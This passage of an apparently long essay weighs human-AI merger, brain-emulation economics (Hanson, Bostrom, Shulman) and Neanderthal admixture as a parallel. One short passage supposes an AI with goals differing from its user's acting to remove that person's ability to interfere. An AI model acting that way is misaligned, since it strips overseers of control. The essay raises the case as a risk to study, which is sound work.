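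A faster connection would help for a while. If an implant made the human steps twice as fast, a system with *h* at 10% would run about 20 times faster than a brain instead of 10. niplav objects that this gain comes only once. Once the machines also double in speed, the merged system is as far behind an AI working alone as it was before.

Phoenix expects people to merge with AI because those who don't will be unable to compete. If he is right, the same competition would continue after everyone had merged, and people who had accepted an implant to keep their jobs would have the same reason to let it do more.

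The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another. A person who approves one plan while the machine carries out another doesn't delay the work. The formula also assumes that rivals compete on speed and that the work is just as good without the human.

niplav adds a danger that doesn't depend on competition. If the AI has goals of its own that differ from the person's, then a person who can interfere with it is an obstacle, and the AI would have a reason to get rid of that person's influence. Merging would therefore be safe only if the AI already wanted what we want, which is the problem that merging was supposed to solve.

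### Whether humans improve the result

Studies of people working with AI give indirect evidence on whether the human steps are worth waiting for. The largest review, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. People with AI did clearly better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than the humans alone when the humans were better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

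The systems in those experiments are now old, but later trials with language models found something similar. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose and let half of the doctors use GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Bean and colleagues asked 1,298 members of the public to work out what was wrong in ten medical scenarios. Language models alone named a relevant condition in 95% of cases, but people using the same models did so in under 35%, no better than people without them.

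Many participants in Bean's trial gave the models incomplete information or failed to pick the right answer from the models' responses. An implant might fix the first problem, so this result partly supports merging. An implant wouldn't obviously have helped the doctors, who could read GPT-4's answers and often stuck to their own view. They would have scored higher by always deferring, but that would have reduced the human share to zero.

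Creative work looks better for humans. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI combined more successfully when creating content than when making decisions. In a 2025 experiment, Ju and Aral had 2,310 people make advertisements in pairs, either with another person or with an AI agent. People paired with AI produced 60% more per person and wrote better text, but the human pairs chose better images. The experiment had no group of AIs working alone, so it doesn't show whether the humans in the mixed pairs were still adding anything.

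Newer models have since surpassed the ones used in all these experiments. Vaccaro's result suggests that as AI improves, each task on which it overtakes us will become one where human involvement hurts performance instead of helping. Chess has already gone through this. In 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers won a tournament against grandmasters who also had computers, but today a human can add little to a strong chess program.

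### How fast a person can think

Musk's plan also depends on the connection being what slows us down, and the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister (2025) argue that it isn't. They collected measurements of people doing things as fast as they can, such as typing, playing video games and solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded. A fast typist manages 120 words a minute, or 10 letters a second, and each letter of English carries about one bit because we can largely guess it from the letters before. That makes 10 bits per second, and the other activities give similar figures. Our senses take in roughly a billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would communicate with a computer through his implant at about 10 bits per second, and say he could use a telephone instead.

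Neuralink's results so far are close to that number, but the implant decodes attempted hand movements, so it may have the limits of hands. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski (2025) object that the figure leaves out the fast unconscious processing that keeps us upright and guides our movements. A study of 17 languages by Coupé and colleagues (2019) put speech at about 39 bits per second, which is still some 25,000 times less than the million Musk hopes for. An implant might exceed these rates by reading activity that never becomes conscious, but then the person wouldn't be choosing what to send.

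The brain's limited capacity affects consent as well as speed. Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, models a person with an implant who has to agree to what the combined system does. The flow of information between brain and machine can't exceed the brain's capacity, Φ, because the brain has to process its side of the exchange. Φ therefore limits how much the person can really consent to, however powerful the machine becomes. Past some point, the system must either slow down to match the person or act without their informed agreement.

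Kitamura's remedy is to add lab-grown brain tissue, which raises Φ but might change who the person is. The paper contains no data, and its conclusion depends on the assumption that whatever directly determines consent must happen in living brain tissue. Someone who thinks a machine can be part of a person's mind would reject that assumption.

### Supplying the goals

Defenders of merger can reply that the human part is more than a slow component because it supplies the goals, and a goal's importance doesn't depend on how much computing it takes. Similarly, when a patient agrees to an operation, the decision is the patient's, even though the surgeons do hours of skilled work and the patient only says yes.

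Musk's layered model of the mind suggests the same reply. The cortex is much more intelligent than the limbic system, yet much of what it does serves limbic desires. A third layer could be more intelligent than both and still serve them.

The formula supports this reply. If a person does only one step in a million, choosing what to aim at and leaving the rest to the machine, the system still runs 999 times faster than a brain, compared with 1,000 times faster with no human. A competitor would therefore gain little by removing the person. niplav describes one way this might work, in which the AI presents possible outcomes, the person signals through the implant how good each one would be, and the AI looks for ways to reach the best one.

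But a goal that is easy to state can still take a lot of resources to achieve. A person might want a long holiday, a garden and safe working conditions for everybody, all of which use resources that a rival system could put into growing. Short instructions also leave many questions unanswered. Someone who tells a machine to look after her family hasn't said whether it may read her daughter's letters. If she answers every such question herself, *h* goes up again, and if the machine answers them, it supplies part of the goal.

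The comparison with the limbic system is also "leaky", as niplav puts it, because the layers of a brain aren't two optimisers with different goals, one more intelligent than the other. They grew together in one body, and the cortex dies if the rest of the body does, whereas a machine layer could carry on without its human. Even within a single brain, the cortex doesn't always obey the limbic system, since people fast and take vows of celibacy.

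### Goals that come from the machine

The reply also assumes that the goals are the person's own. Altman's essay makes this harder to defend, because his evidence that the merge has begun is that "social media feeds determine how we feel" and "search engines decide what we think". If that is merging, machines are influencing our goals.

Altman was exaggerating, but experiments have found smaller effects. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Those people were more likely to argue for that side, and a survey afterwards found that their own opinions had moved towards it too.

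An implant that can stimulate the brain might influence people without using words. In 2014 Mantione and colleagues described a Dutch man treated for obsessive-compulsive disorder with electrodes deep in his brain. Some months later he developed a passion for Johnny Cash, whose music had never meant much to him, and stopped listening to his old favourites. Whenever the stimulation stopped, he went back to them. This is only one patient, and nobody intended the effect, but it shows that a device can change what somebody wants without giving them a reason to want it. An implant that only reads brain activity couldn't do this, but niplav notes that a machine could still manipulate people through what it shows them.

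A goal can be ours even if something outside us shaped it, since parents, teachers and books shape nearly everything we want. We object to influence that bypasses our judgment, or that we would reject if we understood it. A student who learns to love chemistry from a good teacher can usually say what she sees in it. Altman says he became "extremely addicted" to the internet and had to make a real effort to resist, so he was disowning a desire that algorithms had strengthened.

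This gives us a rough test for a merged system. The person is in charge if the machine's behaviour would change when she changed her mind for reasons of her own, and if she could find out how the machine had influenced her and undo it. This holds however little of the thinking happens in her brain. The second condition is harder to meet, because after fifty years of a growing implant, she would be using the implant to check how it had influenced her.

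### Whether the person grows or gets buried

The discussion so far has treated the machine as separate from the person. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a mind can extend beyond the skull. They imagined Inga, who remembers that a museum is on 53rd Street, and Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. Because the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, they concluded that it was part of his mind and that he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. They held that if we would call a process thinking when it happens in the head, we should also call it thinking when it happens elsewhere.

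Clark and Chalmers counted only some handy objects as part of a person's mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because it is always available, he can use it easily and he trusts it automatically. He had also consciously accepted its contents in the past, though Clark and Chalmers were less sure this was necessary.

If they are right, the growing implant may not shrink anybody. The brain's share of the thinking falls to a thousandth, but the person's share stays at 100%, because the machine's thinking is hers. The vestigial human problem would then be a mistake about where the human is. Even cutting out the brain might be like losing a small part of a large mind, if enough of her memories and character had moved into the machine by then. (Whether she could survive that is the question about gradual uploading again.)

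Critics such as Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reply that being connected to a mind doesn't make a thing part of it. Even someone who accepts the thesis for Otto can doubt that it covers the later years of the implant. Otto wrote the notebook himself, while a person whose machine does 999 thousandths of the thinking can't have reviewed most of its conclusions and may be unable to follow them. She trusts the machine automatically, but we also trust the engineers who design our bridges, and their knowledge isn't part of our minds.

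The thesis also leaves open whose mind the combined one is. The notebook is part of Otto's mind, rather than Otto being part of the notebook's, because Otto does the perceiving, planning and acting. In the fiftieth year of the growing implant, the brain might be the machine's notebook, because the machine would do nearly all the perceiving and planning and would only occasionally consult the old brain for a preference or a childhood memory.

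Some people do feel enlarged by a device. Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, had an experimental implant that warned her when a seizure was likely. She came to regard it as part of herself and became far more confident. When the manufacturer ran out of money, she had to have it removed, and she grieved for it. The device did none of her thinking, so feeling at one with a machine doesn't depend on how much the machine does. That feeling can't be the test either, since the man who loved Johnny Cash presumably felt the taste was his own.

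What the human part can still do for itself may be a better guide, and the evidence from present-day AI is mixed. Shin and colleagues (2023) studied more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players and found that human play became better and more original after AI programs surpassed the best players. The players had learned something they could use without the computer. But Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that after four Polish clinics introduced AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies, doctors working without it detected growths in 22% of patients, down from 28% before. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so something else may have caused part of the drop.

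For a long time, it could be unclear whether a growing implant was transforming a person or replacing her. If a woman turned hers off in its tenth year, she might find herself slower but still recognisably herself, with more understanding than she had before the surgery. If she turned it off in the fiftieth year and could no longer follow a conversation or remember what she had been trying to do, most of her mental life would be taking place in the machine. That might still be her life if the machine's aims had grown out of hers and she could still change them. If they hadn't, it would be hard to identify any role for her beyond making the system legally human.

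## Competition among emulated minds and the loss of human traits

An emulated mind runs entirely on a computer, as fast as the hardware allows. Uploading therefore removes the slow biological brain that holds back a merged human-machine system, so there is no longer the same reason to cut out the human part. If an upload is the same person as the original, then the day after everyone uploads, the world contains the same eight billion people, with the same tastes, friendships and grudges.

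Even if every individual survived uploading, most of their human traits could later disappear from the world, because software is easy to copy. Suppose a hundred people make a billion copies each while everyone else makes none. More than nine in ten minds will then be copies of those hundred people. If the copies come to differ a little, and some kinds get more work and so are copied more, the population will go on changing. This is natural selection, with generations only as long as it takes to buy and start another computer.

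### Hanson's model

The economist Robin Hanson has worked out this scenario in the most detail. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he supposes that people learn to model single brain cells long before they understand how a whole brain thinks. They could then move a mind to a computer without knowing how it works, much as programmers move old software to a new machine.

His main example is an uploaded contract lawyer who has no strong feelings about being copied. She might agree to a copy if somebody else pays for it and she expects the copy to find its life worth living. The copy can even start in debt and repay the cost of its hardware from its wages. Suppose contract lawyers earn $200,000 a year and running her costs $5,000. Making more copies remains worthwhile as the wage falls, until it reaches the lowest she would accept. Even if most lawyers refuse to be copied, a few willing ones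 are enough to push wages down this far, provided they can't agree to keep wages up. A large share of all contract lawyers could end up being copies of one woman.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) extends this to a society of "ems" (emulated minds). He expects nearly all wages to fall to within about four times the cost of the hardware by the time 1,000 people have been scanned for work and engineers have found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. Talent doesn't protect an em's pay, because the most able em can be as plentiful as any other. In his scenario, most ems work hard for at least half their waking hours, usually in virtual offices, and typically run about a thousand times faster than a human brain. The era might last a calendar year or two but seem like several thousand years to the ems.

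Hanson's estimates of how many originals would supply most of the copies vary from "the first few dozen uploads" in 1994 to a few hundred people in his summary for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy and a thousand in the book. Even a thousand would be one person in eight million. The rest of us needn't die or even become poor, since Hanson expects total wealth to grow so fast that anyone with shares or land could retire on them. But if there were a trillion ems, eight billion retired people would be less than 1% of all minds.

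The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2016) argues that employers would mostly copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. If so, much of what Hanson infers about ems from ordinary human behaviour is wrong, and the range of human character could narrow drastically before anyone had altered a mind.

The model also assumes that uploads arrive before AI that can do most jobs. Hanson guessed that AI would be less than halfway to human abilities when uploads arrived, which looks unlikely now that AI does much skilled office work and nobody has convincingly emulated a fly. If AI were cheaper than an upload at every job, nobody would pay to copy the lawyer, and uploads would have to live on what they owned. A kind of selection would still occur, because uploads who spent their savings on more copies would eventually outnumber those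 who spent them on pleasure.

### Why ems might stay human for a time

Hanson thinks almost all ems would have minds near the range of human variation, mainly because brains are too complicated to redesign. Engineers could make some adjustments by trial and error, but couldn't usefully rearrange a mind they didn't understand. He therefore expects ems to have weaker inclinations towards art, sex or parenting, without losing any major human capacity. He expects the longest-lasting features to be those that support social life, embody shared standards or are common to most mammals.

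Within those limits, values could still change a lot. Hanson argued in 1994 that selection would favour uploads whose choices earned their line of copies the most money in the long run. Uploads who were reluctant to copy themselves would become rarer, as would those who made copies just for companionship and couldn't support them. Selection would also favour a relaxed attitude to death. A copy that ran out of money would have to give up its hardware. Many people would refuse to risk that, but others might think it no worse than getting drunk at a party and not remembering it.

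Hanson thought the desire for children might be the hardest value to change. It would also be one of the least useful, since an adult copy can work at once and a child takes years to raise. So even Hanson's version, which keeps minds recognisably human, has little room for raising children, which many people consider the centre of their lives.

He also does not claim that this would last. The upload era would end once people could substantially reorganise brains or build human-level AI cheaply, and he finds it hard to predict anything beyond that.

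### Bostrom's two bleaker futures

Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) distinguishes *eudaemonic* agents, who spend some of their resources on things they value for their own sake (such as humour, love, games and art), from agents who spend everything on acquiring more resources and reproducing. If the two kinds compete freely, the second gradually crowds out the first. We enjoy dancing and conversation partly because they helped our ancestors survive and have children, but Bostrom sees no guarantee that they will remain useful. The fittest way of life might be endless drudgery for tiny gains in output.

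In his other scenario, uploads begin by buying specialised software for tasks they used to do with their own minds, perhaps arithmetic first and later planning. Each purchase makes them more efficient. Eventually such modules do everything, exchanging information in standard formats, and no part of the system is organised like a person. If consciousness depends on a kind of organisation that isn't the most efficient one, it disappears, leaving a rich and intricate civilisation that contains no one whose life could go well or badly.

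Chalmers's argument that consciousness would survive gradual uploading doesn't show that it would also survive outsourcing. The argument depends on artificial neurons preserving the brain's functional organisation, which outsourcing changes. If the work remained good, customers would have no reason to notice that anything was missing.

*Technology will destroy human nature* compares the process to Spiegelman's monster. In the 1960s, the biologist Sol Spiegelman put a virus's RNA in a test tube with an enzyme that copied it, and kept transferring some of the product to a fresh tube. The RNA no longer had to infect anything, so shorter strands, which copied faster, took over. After 74 transfers, the strands had lost 83% of their length, including most of what had made them a virus. Uploads would likewise no longer need many of the traits their ancestors needed, such as an appetite for food.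 Unlike RNA, however, uploads could see what they were losing, value it, and object.

Bostrom doesn't predict either future. He is arguing against the comfortable assumption that evolution will tend to produce things we would value.

### Groups of copies that act as one

Competition might change the relationship between individuals as well as their tastes. Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition would favour *superorganisms*, groups of related emulations whose members are ready to be deleted for their shared aims.

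Much of the advantage comes from how much our productivity varies. A firm could save an emulation when it was rested and keen, start a copy for an hour's task, then delete the copy and use the same hardware for a fresh one. Shulman thinks this might increase output severalfold. The firm could also test copies thoroughly for loyalty and delete them before new experiences made them less loyal. An emulation that wanted to go on living after its task would struggle to compete.

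Uploads who are willing to be deleted may not find this strange. Followers of Parfit might think that little is lost if a nearly identical copy carries on, and a soldier who would die for her country once might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her life. Even an upload who cares only about her own future selves has a reason to encourage this willingness in them. If she is about to become two people and cares equally about both, she will want each to care about the other as much as about herself.

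Shulman also imagines a war in which the side that attacks first wins but loses 90% of its population. That would be a disaster for ordinary people, but for a superorganism it would be no worse than routine deletion, because it could replace its dead as soon as it had new hardware.

Hanson replied in "Shulman On Superorgs", a post on his blog *Overcoming Bias*, that sharing values gets harder as groups get bigger. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and there may be no way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A group that kept going back to a single saved copy would therefore innovate less, and extreme loyalty might make its members somewhat less mentally agile. He thinks property, contracts and trade would provide most of the same benefits, since an em can agree before its creation that its life will end when it can no longer cover its own costs.

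This is a good reply to the idea that one superorganism would take over the world. But Hanson concedes that his version would also select for people who peacefully accept such deals, though less strongly. In both versions, attachment to one's own continued life would become a competitive disadvantage.

### An example with numbers

Suppose there are two variants of upload in equal numbers, alike except that one spends some of its time on play. In each round of copying, the playful variant leaves 0.95 copies for every one that its rival leaves. After *n* rounds, its share of the population is

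0.95ⁿ / (1 + 0.95ⁿ).

After 100 rounds this is about 0.6%. The table also shows what happens if play costs less.

| Rounds | Playful share at 0.95 copies | At 0.99 copies | At 0.999 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 37% | 47% | 50% |
| 50 | 7% | 38% | 49% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 27% | 48% |
| 500 | practically none | 0.7% | 38% |

At 25 years per generation, 100 rounds of selection would take humans 2,500 years. An upload running a thousand times faster than a brain experiences a year in less than nine hours, so 100 rounds, at one per experienced year, would take about five weeks. Selection could eliminate play without anyone banning it or any playful upload giving it up.

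The playful variant might still be numerous. Among a trillion uploads, 0.6% would be six billion, not far short of the number of people alive today. While the supply of hardware keeps growing, the number of playful uploads can rise even as their share falls. They are in danger once growth slows and they have to outbid their rivals for the same computers. In Hanson's economy, wages barely cover the rent, so uploads that earn 5% less may be unable to pay it unless they have savings.

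### Whether play, love and curiosity pay

Some leisure increases output, although the example assumes that play only reduces it. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) quotes Hanson's figures on mental fatigue, which show performance dropping by about 0.1% a minute during work and recovering by about 1% a minute during rest. At those rates, it is worth spending about a tenth of the working day on breaks, and an em who never stopped would get less done. Selection would therefore remove only the leisure that didn't make up for the working time it took.

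Copying could allow ems generous leisure with little loss of work. In one arrangement the review describes, an em spends every day on holiday, and each morning the firm makes a thousand copies of her, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a delightful life and starts work in a good mood. The holidays occupy only about a thousandth of the firm's ems, which corresponds to the last column of the table, where the playful variant hardly declines in 100 rounds. The capacity for play would survive, but almost all the ems would be working at any moment.

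Hanson expects love and friendship to last because teams that socialise together work more reliably, and he thinks married people are more productive. Curiosity is less likely to last. One em can learn a trade and then supply any number of trained copies, and Hanson expects growth to depend less on innovation than it does now, so a few curious minds might be enough for everybody.

Art and humour might survive as a way of showing off, since being funny is hard to fake. Bostrom considers this possibility but doubts we can rely on it, because uploads could find more direct ways to prove their abilities, such as letting others inspect their minds. Hanson likewise expects ems to show off less than we do, partly because others will already know them well from their copies.

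Whether ems would enjoy their work is also uncertain. Hanson says they would love their jobs, and that employers seldom use pain today because it motivates skilled workers badly. Caplan answers that employers avoid pain because free workers would quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't quit, and the fear of execution seems to have motivated them well enough. If frightened ems are as productive as happy ones, competition does not protect their happiness.

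Which traits survive depends largely on who does the selecting. *The Selfish Machine*, which is about AI systems, argues that the process resembles domestication when people with foresight choose which systems to reproduce. Even a ruthless market might then favour obedient and peaceful traits over selfish ones. The same could be true of uploads while humans are the customers, and customers who liked company might pay for wit and kindness. But obedience isn't among the traits most people would be proudest to pass on, and customers who are competing themselves may be unable to pay extra for wit and kindness.

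### How finely anyone could edit a mind

Play can disappear without the loss of anything useful only if the two are separable. A reader of Caplan's review suggested keeping an em's intellect and removing its self-awareness. Hanson replied that nobody knows of a part of the brain for self-awareness that could be removed without stopping the rest from working. The reader answered that people who could emulate brains would have an unlimited supply of test subjects and would soon learn how to remove self-awareness.

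Shulman describes how such learning might work. Experimenters could alter thousands of copies in ways that imitate drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Most copies would end up impaired or mentally ill, but the experimenters could delete those and start the next round from the best of the rest. Dog breeders produced dachshunds in much the same way, without knowing any genetics.

So a lack of understanding would slow the process without stopping it. Still, if love and curiosity rely on many of the same mechanisms as judgment, a mind that lost them might become worse at its job, and the experimenters would discard it. Nobody knows how closely these traits are connected. Hanson's milder forecast requires little editing, because people who care little for play already exist and could be selected. Bostrom's empty civilisation would require much deeper changes.

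### Whether coordination could stop it

In the example, a modest tax that removed one in twenty of the non-playing variant's copies each round would cancel its advantage and keep both variants at half the population. If 1% of the non-players evaded it, however, the evaders would grow from 0.5% of the population to about 46% after 100 rounds and over 90% after 150.

Hanson argues in *The Age of Em* that limits on reproduction select for whoever is best at getting around them, so partial limits may not solve the problem. Stopping selection would take forceful control of almost all reproduction worldwide, and he thinks people are nowhere near able to coordinate that well. Early on, he advised governments to tax copying instead of banning it, but the purpose was to compensate people whose wages fell, not to preserve human traits.

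Rivalry between countries makes agreement harder. If one country let uploads multiply and its economy doubled every month while a cautious neighbour's doubled once a year, the first economy would grow 4,096-fold in the time the second took to double. Shulman expects such a neighbour to drop its rules or have them overridden, perhaps by force. Caplan finds monthly doubling far-fetched, given obstacles such as zoning laws and scarce materials, and would be amazed if uploads even doubled today's growth rate. If he is right, governments would have much longer to negotiate.

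Bostrom proposes a *singleton* as the remedy, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, such as a democratic world government. It could support eudaemonic agents and restrain the rest, but it would have to exist before settlers spread too far into space to be controlled.

Shulman thinks emulations could make a singleton easier to achieve. Two countries that distrusted each other could set up joint inspection teams containing copies loyal to each side. After every visit, the inspectors would return to an earlier saved state so they couldn't carry military secrets home. The same methods would suit a tyrant just as well, since a government could assign one loyal copy to watch each resident and replace it before it grew tired or sympathetic. Shulman accepts that these methods could enforce a liberal constitution or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

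Even a well-meaning singleton would have to decide which traits to protect. People who wrote rules to preserve love and curiosity might also preserve some of their own prejudices, and a system strong enough to stop evolution would be hard for later generations to correct.

As a more modest measure, Shulman also suggests carefully selecting and testing the earliest emulations for benevolence. If Hanson is right that most later minds would come from a few originals, that choice could matter more than any law passed afterwards. But benevolent uploads would still face competitive pressure to earn enough to pay their rent.

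### Hanson on ems as our descendants

Hanson regards ems as our descendants and doesn't see these changes as the end of humanity. He expects us to find their ways strange, just as our ancestors would find ours. He thinks attitudes change more because people adapt to new situations than because of moral progress, so our distaste for em life is poor evidence that it would be worse than ours. He calls the present a "dreamtime", a brief period when wealth lets us behave in ways that leave fewer descendants, as low birth rates in rich countries show. He thinks this period would end even if no one built an em, unless people coordinated very strongly. He asks readers to try hard to see the em world from its residents' point of view before disowning them.

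Caplan says that he and almost everyone else would count only biological humans as their descendants. Even if copies count, nearly all emulated minds would be other people's descendants, because so few of us would be copied. Hanson acknowledges this and tells people who don't want to be copied to get used to leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage".

Hanson's request that we see a world from its residents' point of view is reasonable for the contract lawyer, who has colleagues she likes and remembers her holidays. If her world is a transformation of ours, a great many people took no part in that transformation. We couldn't do what Hanson asks for Bostrom's civilisation of modules, because it has no residents and therefore no point of view.

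## What human evolution and cultural assimilation show

If ems ever exist, they may see us roughly as we see the Neanderthals. One human population has given way to another many times, and most people alive today descend from both populations in at least one of those cases.

### What survives of the Neanderthals and Denisovans

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia from at least 430,000 years ago until about 40,000 years ago. Their ancestors separated from ours roughly half a million years ago. Geneticists identified the Denisovans, relatives of the Neanderthals in Asia, in 2010 from a finger bone found in Siberia. Modern humans who left Africa had children with both groups.

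Geneticists date this mixing by the length of the segments people inherited. The child of a Neanderthal and a modern human has whole Neanderthal chromosomes, and the reshuffling of DNA in each later generation breaks them into shorter pieces. *Neanderthal ancestry through time* (Iasi, Chintalapati and colleagues, 2024) compared such segments in 59 ancient and 275 living people and concluded that nearly all the mixing happened in a single long period, between 50,500 and 43,500 years ago. *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* (Sümer, Rougier and colleagues, 2024) studied seven people who lived in what are now Germany and Czechia about 45,000 years ago. These people's Neanderthal segments were long enough to show that the mixing had happened only about 80 generations earlier, between 45,000 and 49,000 years ago. The Denisovan mixing came later, since everyone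 with Denisovan ancestry also has Neanderthal ancestry from this period.

Most people whose ancestors come from outside Africa have 1 to 2% Neanderthal ancestry, according to the Max Planck Society's *New timeline for Neandertal gene flow event* (2024). *Tracing Neanderthal ancestry patterns through successive population expansions in Europe* explains that this share fell quickly at first, as natural selection removed harmful variants, and has been stable for the past 40,000 years. Denisovan ancestry is highest in Oceania. In *Recent advances in methods to characterize archaic introgression in modern humans*, Peede, Bañuelos and colleagues cite figures of 4 to 6% for the region. The preprint *50,000 years of Evolutionary History of India*, which uses a different method, estimates about 1.8% for Oceania and 0.1% for South and East Asia.

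Different people carry different pieces, so far more of the Neanderthal genome survives across a population than in any one person. The University of Washington's *Neanderthal lineages excavated from modern human genomes* (2014) recovered just over 20% of it from 665 people. The Indian preprint recovered about half, or 1.5 billion of three billion letters, from about 2,700 people, along with about a fifth of a Denisovan genome. The total probably won't rise much further. *The Neanderthal population history and the introgression landscape*, a 2026 preprint on 45,000 British genomes, reports that rare segments are still turning up but the total is close to levelling off, and that large stretches of the genome have no Neanderthal DNA in anyone.

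Neanderthals died out, even though some of their DNA survives. Nobody alive has a Neanderthal's body or grew up as Neanderthals did. About 6.7 billion people live outside Africa, and if each has 1.5% Neanderthal DNA, together they carry as much of it as 100 million Neanderthals would. Estimates of the number of Neanderthals alive at any one time run from a few thousand to 70,000. There would then be far more Neanderthal DNA today than when Neanderthals were alive, but it consists of many copies of scattered pieces, so the amount doesn't show that Neanderthals survived.

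### Why the Neanderthals disappeared

Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025), in *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, sort the explanations into four groups, which can be combined:

- Neanderthal populations were too small and isolated to last.
- The climate changed, or new diseases arrived.
- Modern humans outcompeted them.
- Interbreeding absorbed them into our own population.

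On the first three explanations, modern humans replaced the Neanderthals while having some children with them, but on the fourth, what happened was closer to a merger.

*Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* combines several of the first three explanations. Neanderthal numbers fell even though the area that suited them did not shrink. Scattered groups may have been unable to reach the better land or each other, while newcomers with similar needs moved into the same places. Nobody has found good evidence that Neanderthals and the newcomers fought.

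Amadei and colleagues show that absorption could have been enough in principle. In their model neither species has any advantage. Every so often some modern humans join a Neanderthal community of constant size and take the place of a fraction χ of its members. After *j* rounds, the share of gene copies that come from Neanderthals is

(1 − χ)ʲ.

If χ is 2% and there is one round per century, the Neanderthal share falls to half in about 3,400 years and to 13% in 10,000, even if no Neanderthal loses a fight or goes hungry. After about 26,000 years, 99% of the community would have two modern human copies of any given gene.

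Evidence from June 2026 makes the simple version of this hard to believe. *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026) reports that geneticists now have nuclear DNA from 16 Neanderthals who lived less than 50,000 years ago, and that none of them had recent modern human ancestors. But all 13 modern humans known from Eurasia before 40,000 years ago had Neanderthal ancestry, and four had a Neanderthal ancestor within the previous ten generations. If modern humans had kept joining Neanderthal communities, we would expect some late Neanderthals to have had modern human grandparents.

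Amadei and colleagues had anticipated something like this, suggesting that the last people we would still classify as Neanderthals came from isolated groups that the newcomers had missed. That keeps the model viable but leaves it with little direct support. In addition, many of the 16 come from Belgium and France, and more mixing may have happened elsewhere. The palaeoanthropologist Hawks, in *Tracing the wave of Neanderthal-modern interactions*, thinks mixing eventually extended across most of the Neanderthals' range, from Afghanistan to France.

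Bossoms Mesa and colleagues also found no build-up of harmful mutations, which counts against the idea that the Neanderthals slowly declined through bad genes. One explanation they offer for the one-sided mixing is that children of mixed couples mostly grew up among modern humans. If so, the Neanderthal parents' descendants would have learned another people's way of life.

An earlier meeting may have had the opposite result. *A high-coverage Neandertal genome from the Altai Mountains reveals population structure* confirms that Neanderthals had received some DNA from relatives of early modern humans by about 200,000 years ago. A paper called *Hypothesis* conjectures that modern humans spread into Eurasia about 300,000 years ago and bred with the people there until only about 5% modern human ancestry was left, while the newcomers' technology stayed in use. If so, the Neanderthals inherited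 a culture from people who were only a small part of their ancestry.

On present evidence, the end of the Neanderthals looks mostly like a replacement with a small merger inside it.

### The mixed ancestry of modern humans

The seven people whom Sümer and colleagues studied were *Homo sapiens* from a population of a few hundred that left no descendants among people living today. Neanderthals, whom many biologists class as a different species, are ancestors of billions of people. Defining humanity by species would therefore include a population with no living descendants but, if Neanderthals are a different species, exclude some of our own ancestors.

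Modern humans may be the product of a much older merger. Cousins, Scally and Durbin (2025), in *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure*, infer from present-day genomes that two populations separated about 1.5 million years ago and rejoined about 300,000 years ago, one contributing about 80% of the ancestry of everyone alive and the other about 20%. They would have been apart for 1.2 million years, more than twice as long as modern humans and Neanderthals were. DNA from the population that contributed less tends to lie far from genes, which suggests that much of it was harmful in combination with the other population's DNA.

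This result depends on a statistical model, and nobody has identified bones from either population. Ancient genomes offer only a weak check. *Homo sapiens-specific evolution unveiled by ancient southern African genomes* dates the deepest split among *Homo sapiens* populations to about 300,000 years ago, which is consistent with an older mixing but doesn't require one.

If Cousins and colleagues are right, then no single population 500,000 years ago was humanity at an earlier stage. Hull and Ghiselin could still treat our species as one historical individual, much as a river with two sources is one river. But we could no longer assign every ancient group either to our line or to another one, because the smaller of the two populations was a separate line for over a million years before it contributed a fifth of our ancestry.

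### A small population joins a large one

Suppose 1,000 people live in the hills and 9,000 in the valley below, and the two groups have lived apart for a very long time. A new road connects them. From then on, everyone marries without regard to origin, and every couple has two children.

A tenth of all gene copies still come from the hills after the road opens, but they are combined differently. For any gene on which the groups differed, 1% of people (0.1²) will have two hill copies, 18% will have one of each, and 81% will have none. If everyone in the hills had a trait that requires two hill copies of one gene, the number of people with it will fall from 1,000 to 100. If the trait requires two hill copies of each of two genes, about one person in the whole population will have it. If hill people were on average ten centimetres shorter because of many small genetic effects, the merged population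 will average one centimetre shorter than the valley people did.

The family trees look very different. The table assumes that nobody's ancestors were related to each other.

| Generations since the road opened | Ancestors in that first generation | People with at least one hill ancestor | People with only hill ancestors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 19% | 1% |
| 2 | 4 | 34% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 8 | 57% | practically none |
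| 4 | 16 | 81% | practically none |
| 5 | 32 | 97% | practically none |
| 6 | 64 | 99.9% | practically none |

After about 150 years, the hill people no longer exist as a separate population, but nearly everyone descends from them. It is hard to say who lost anything, since nobody died early and hill families had as many children as anyone else.

The same table shows that the valley population has also ended as a separate group, since 99.9% of the sixth generation have a hill ancestor and only 0.1% are of pure valley descent. Because the resulting population looks like the valley people, we are still inclined to say that they carried on and absorbed the hill people, although descent gives us no reason to treat the two groups differently.

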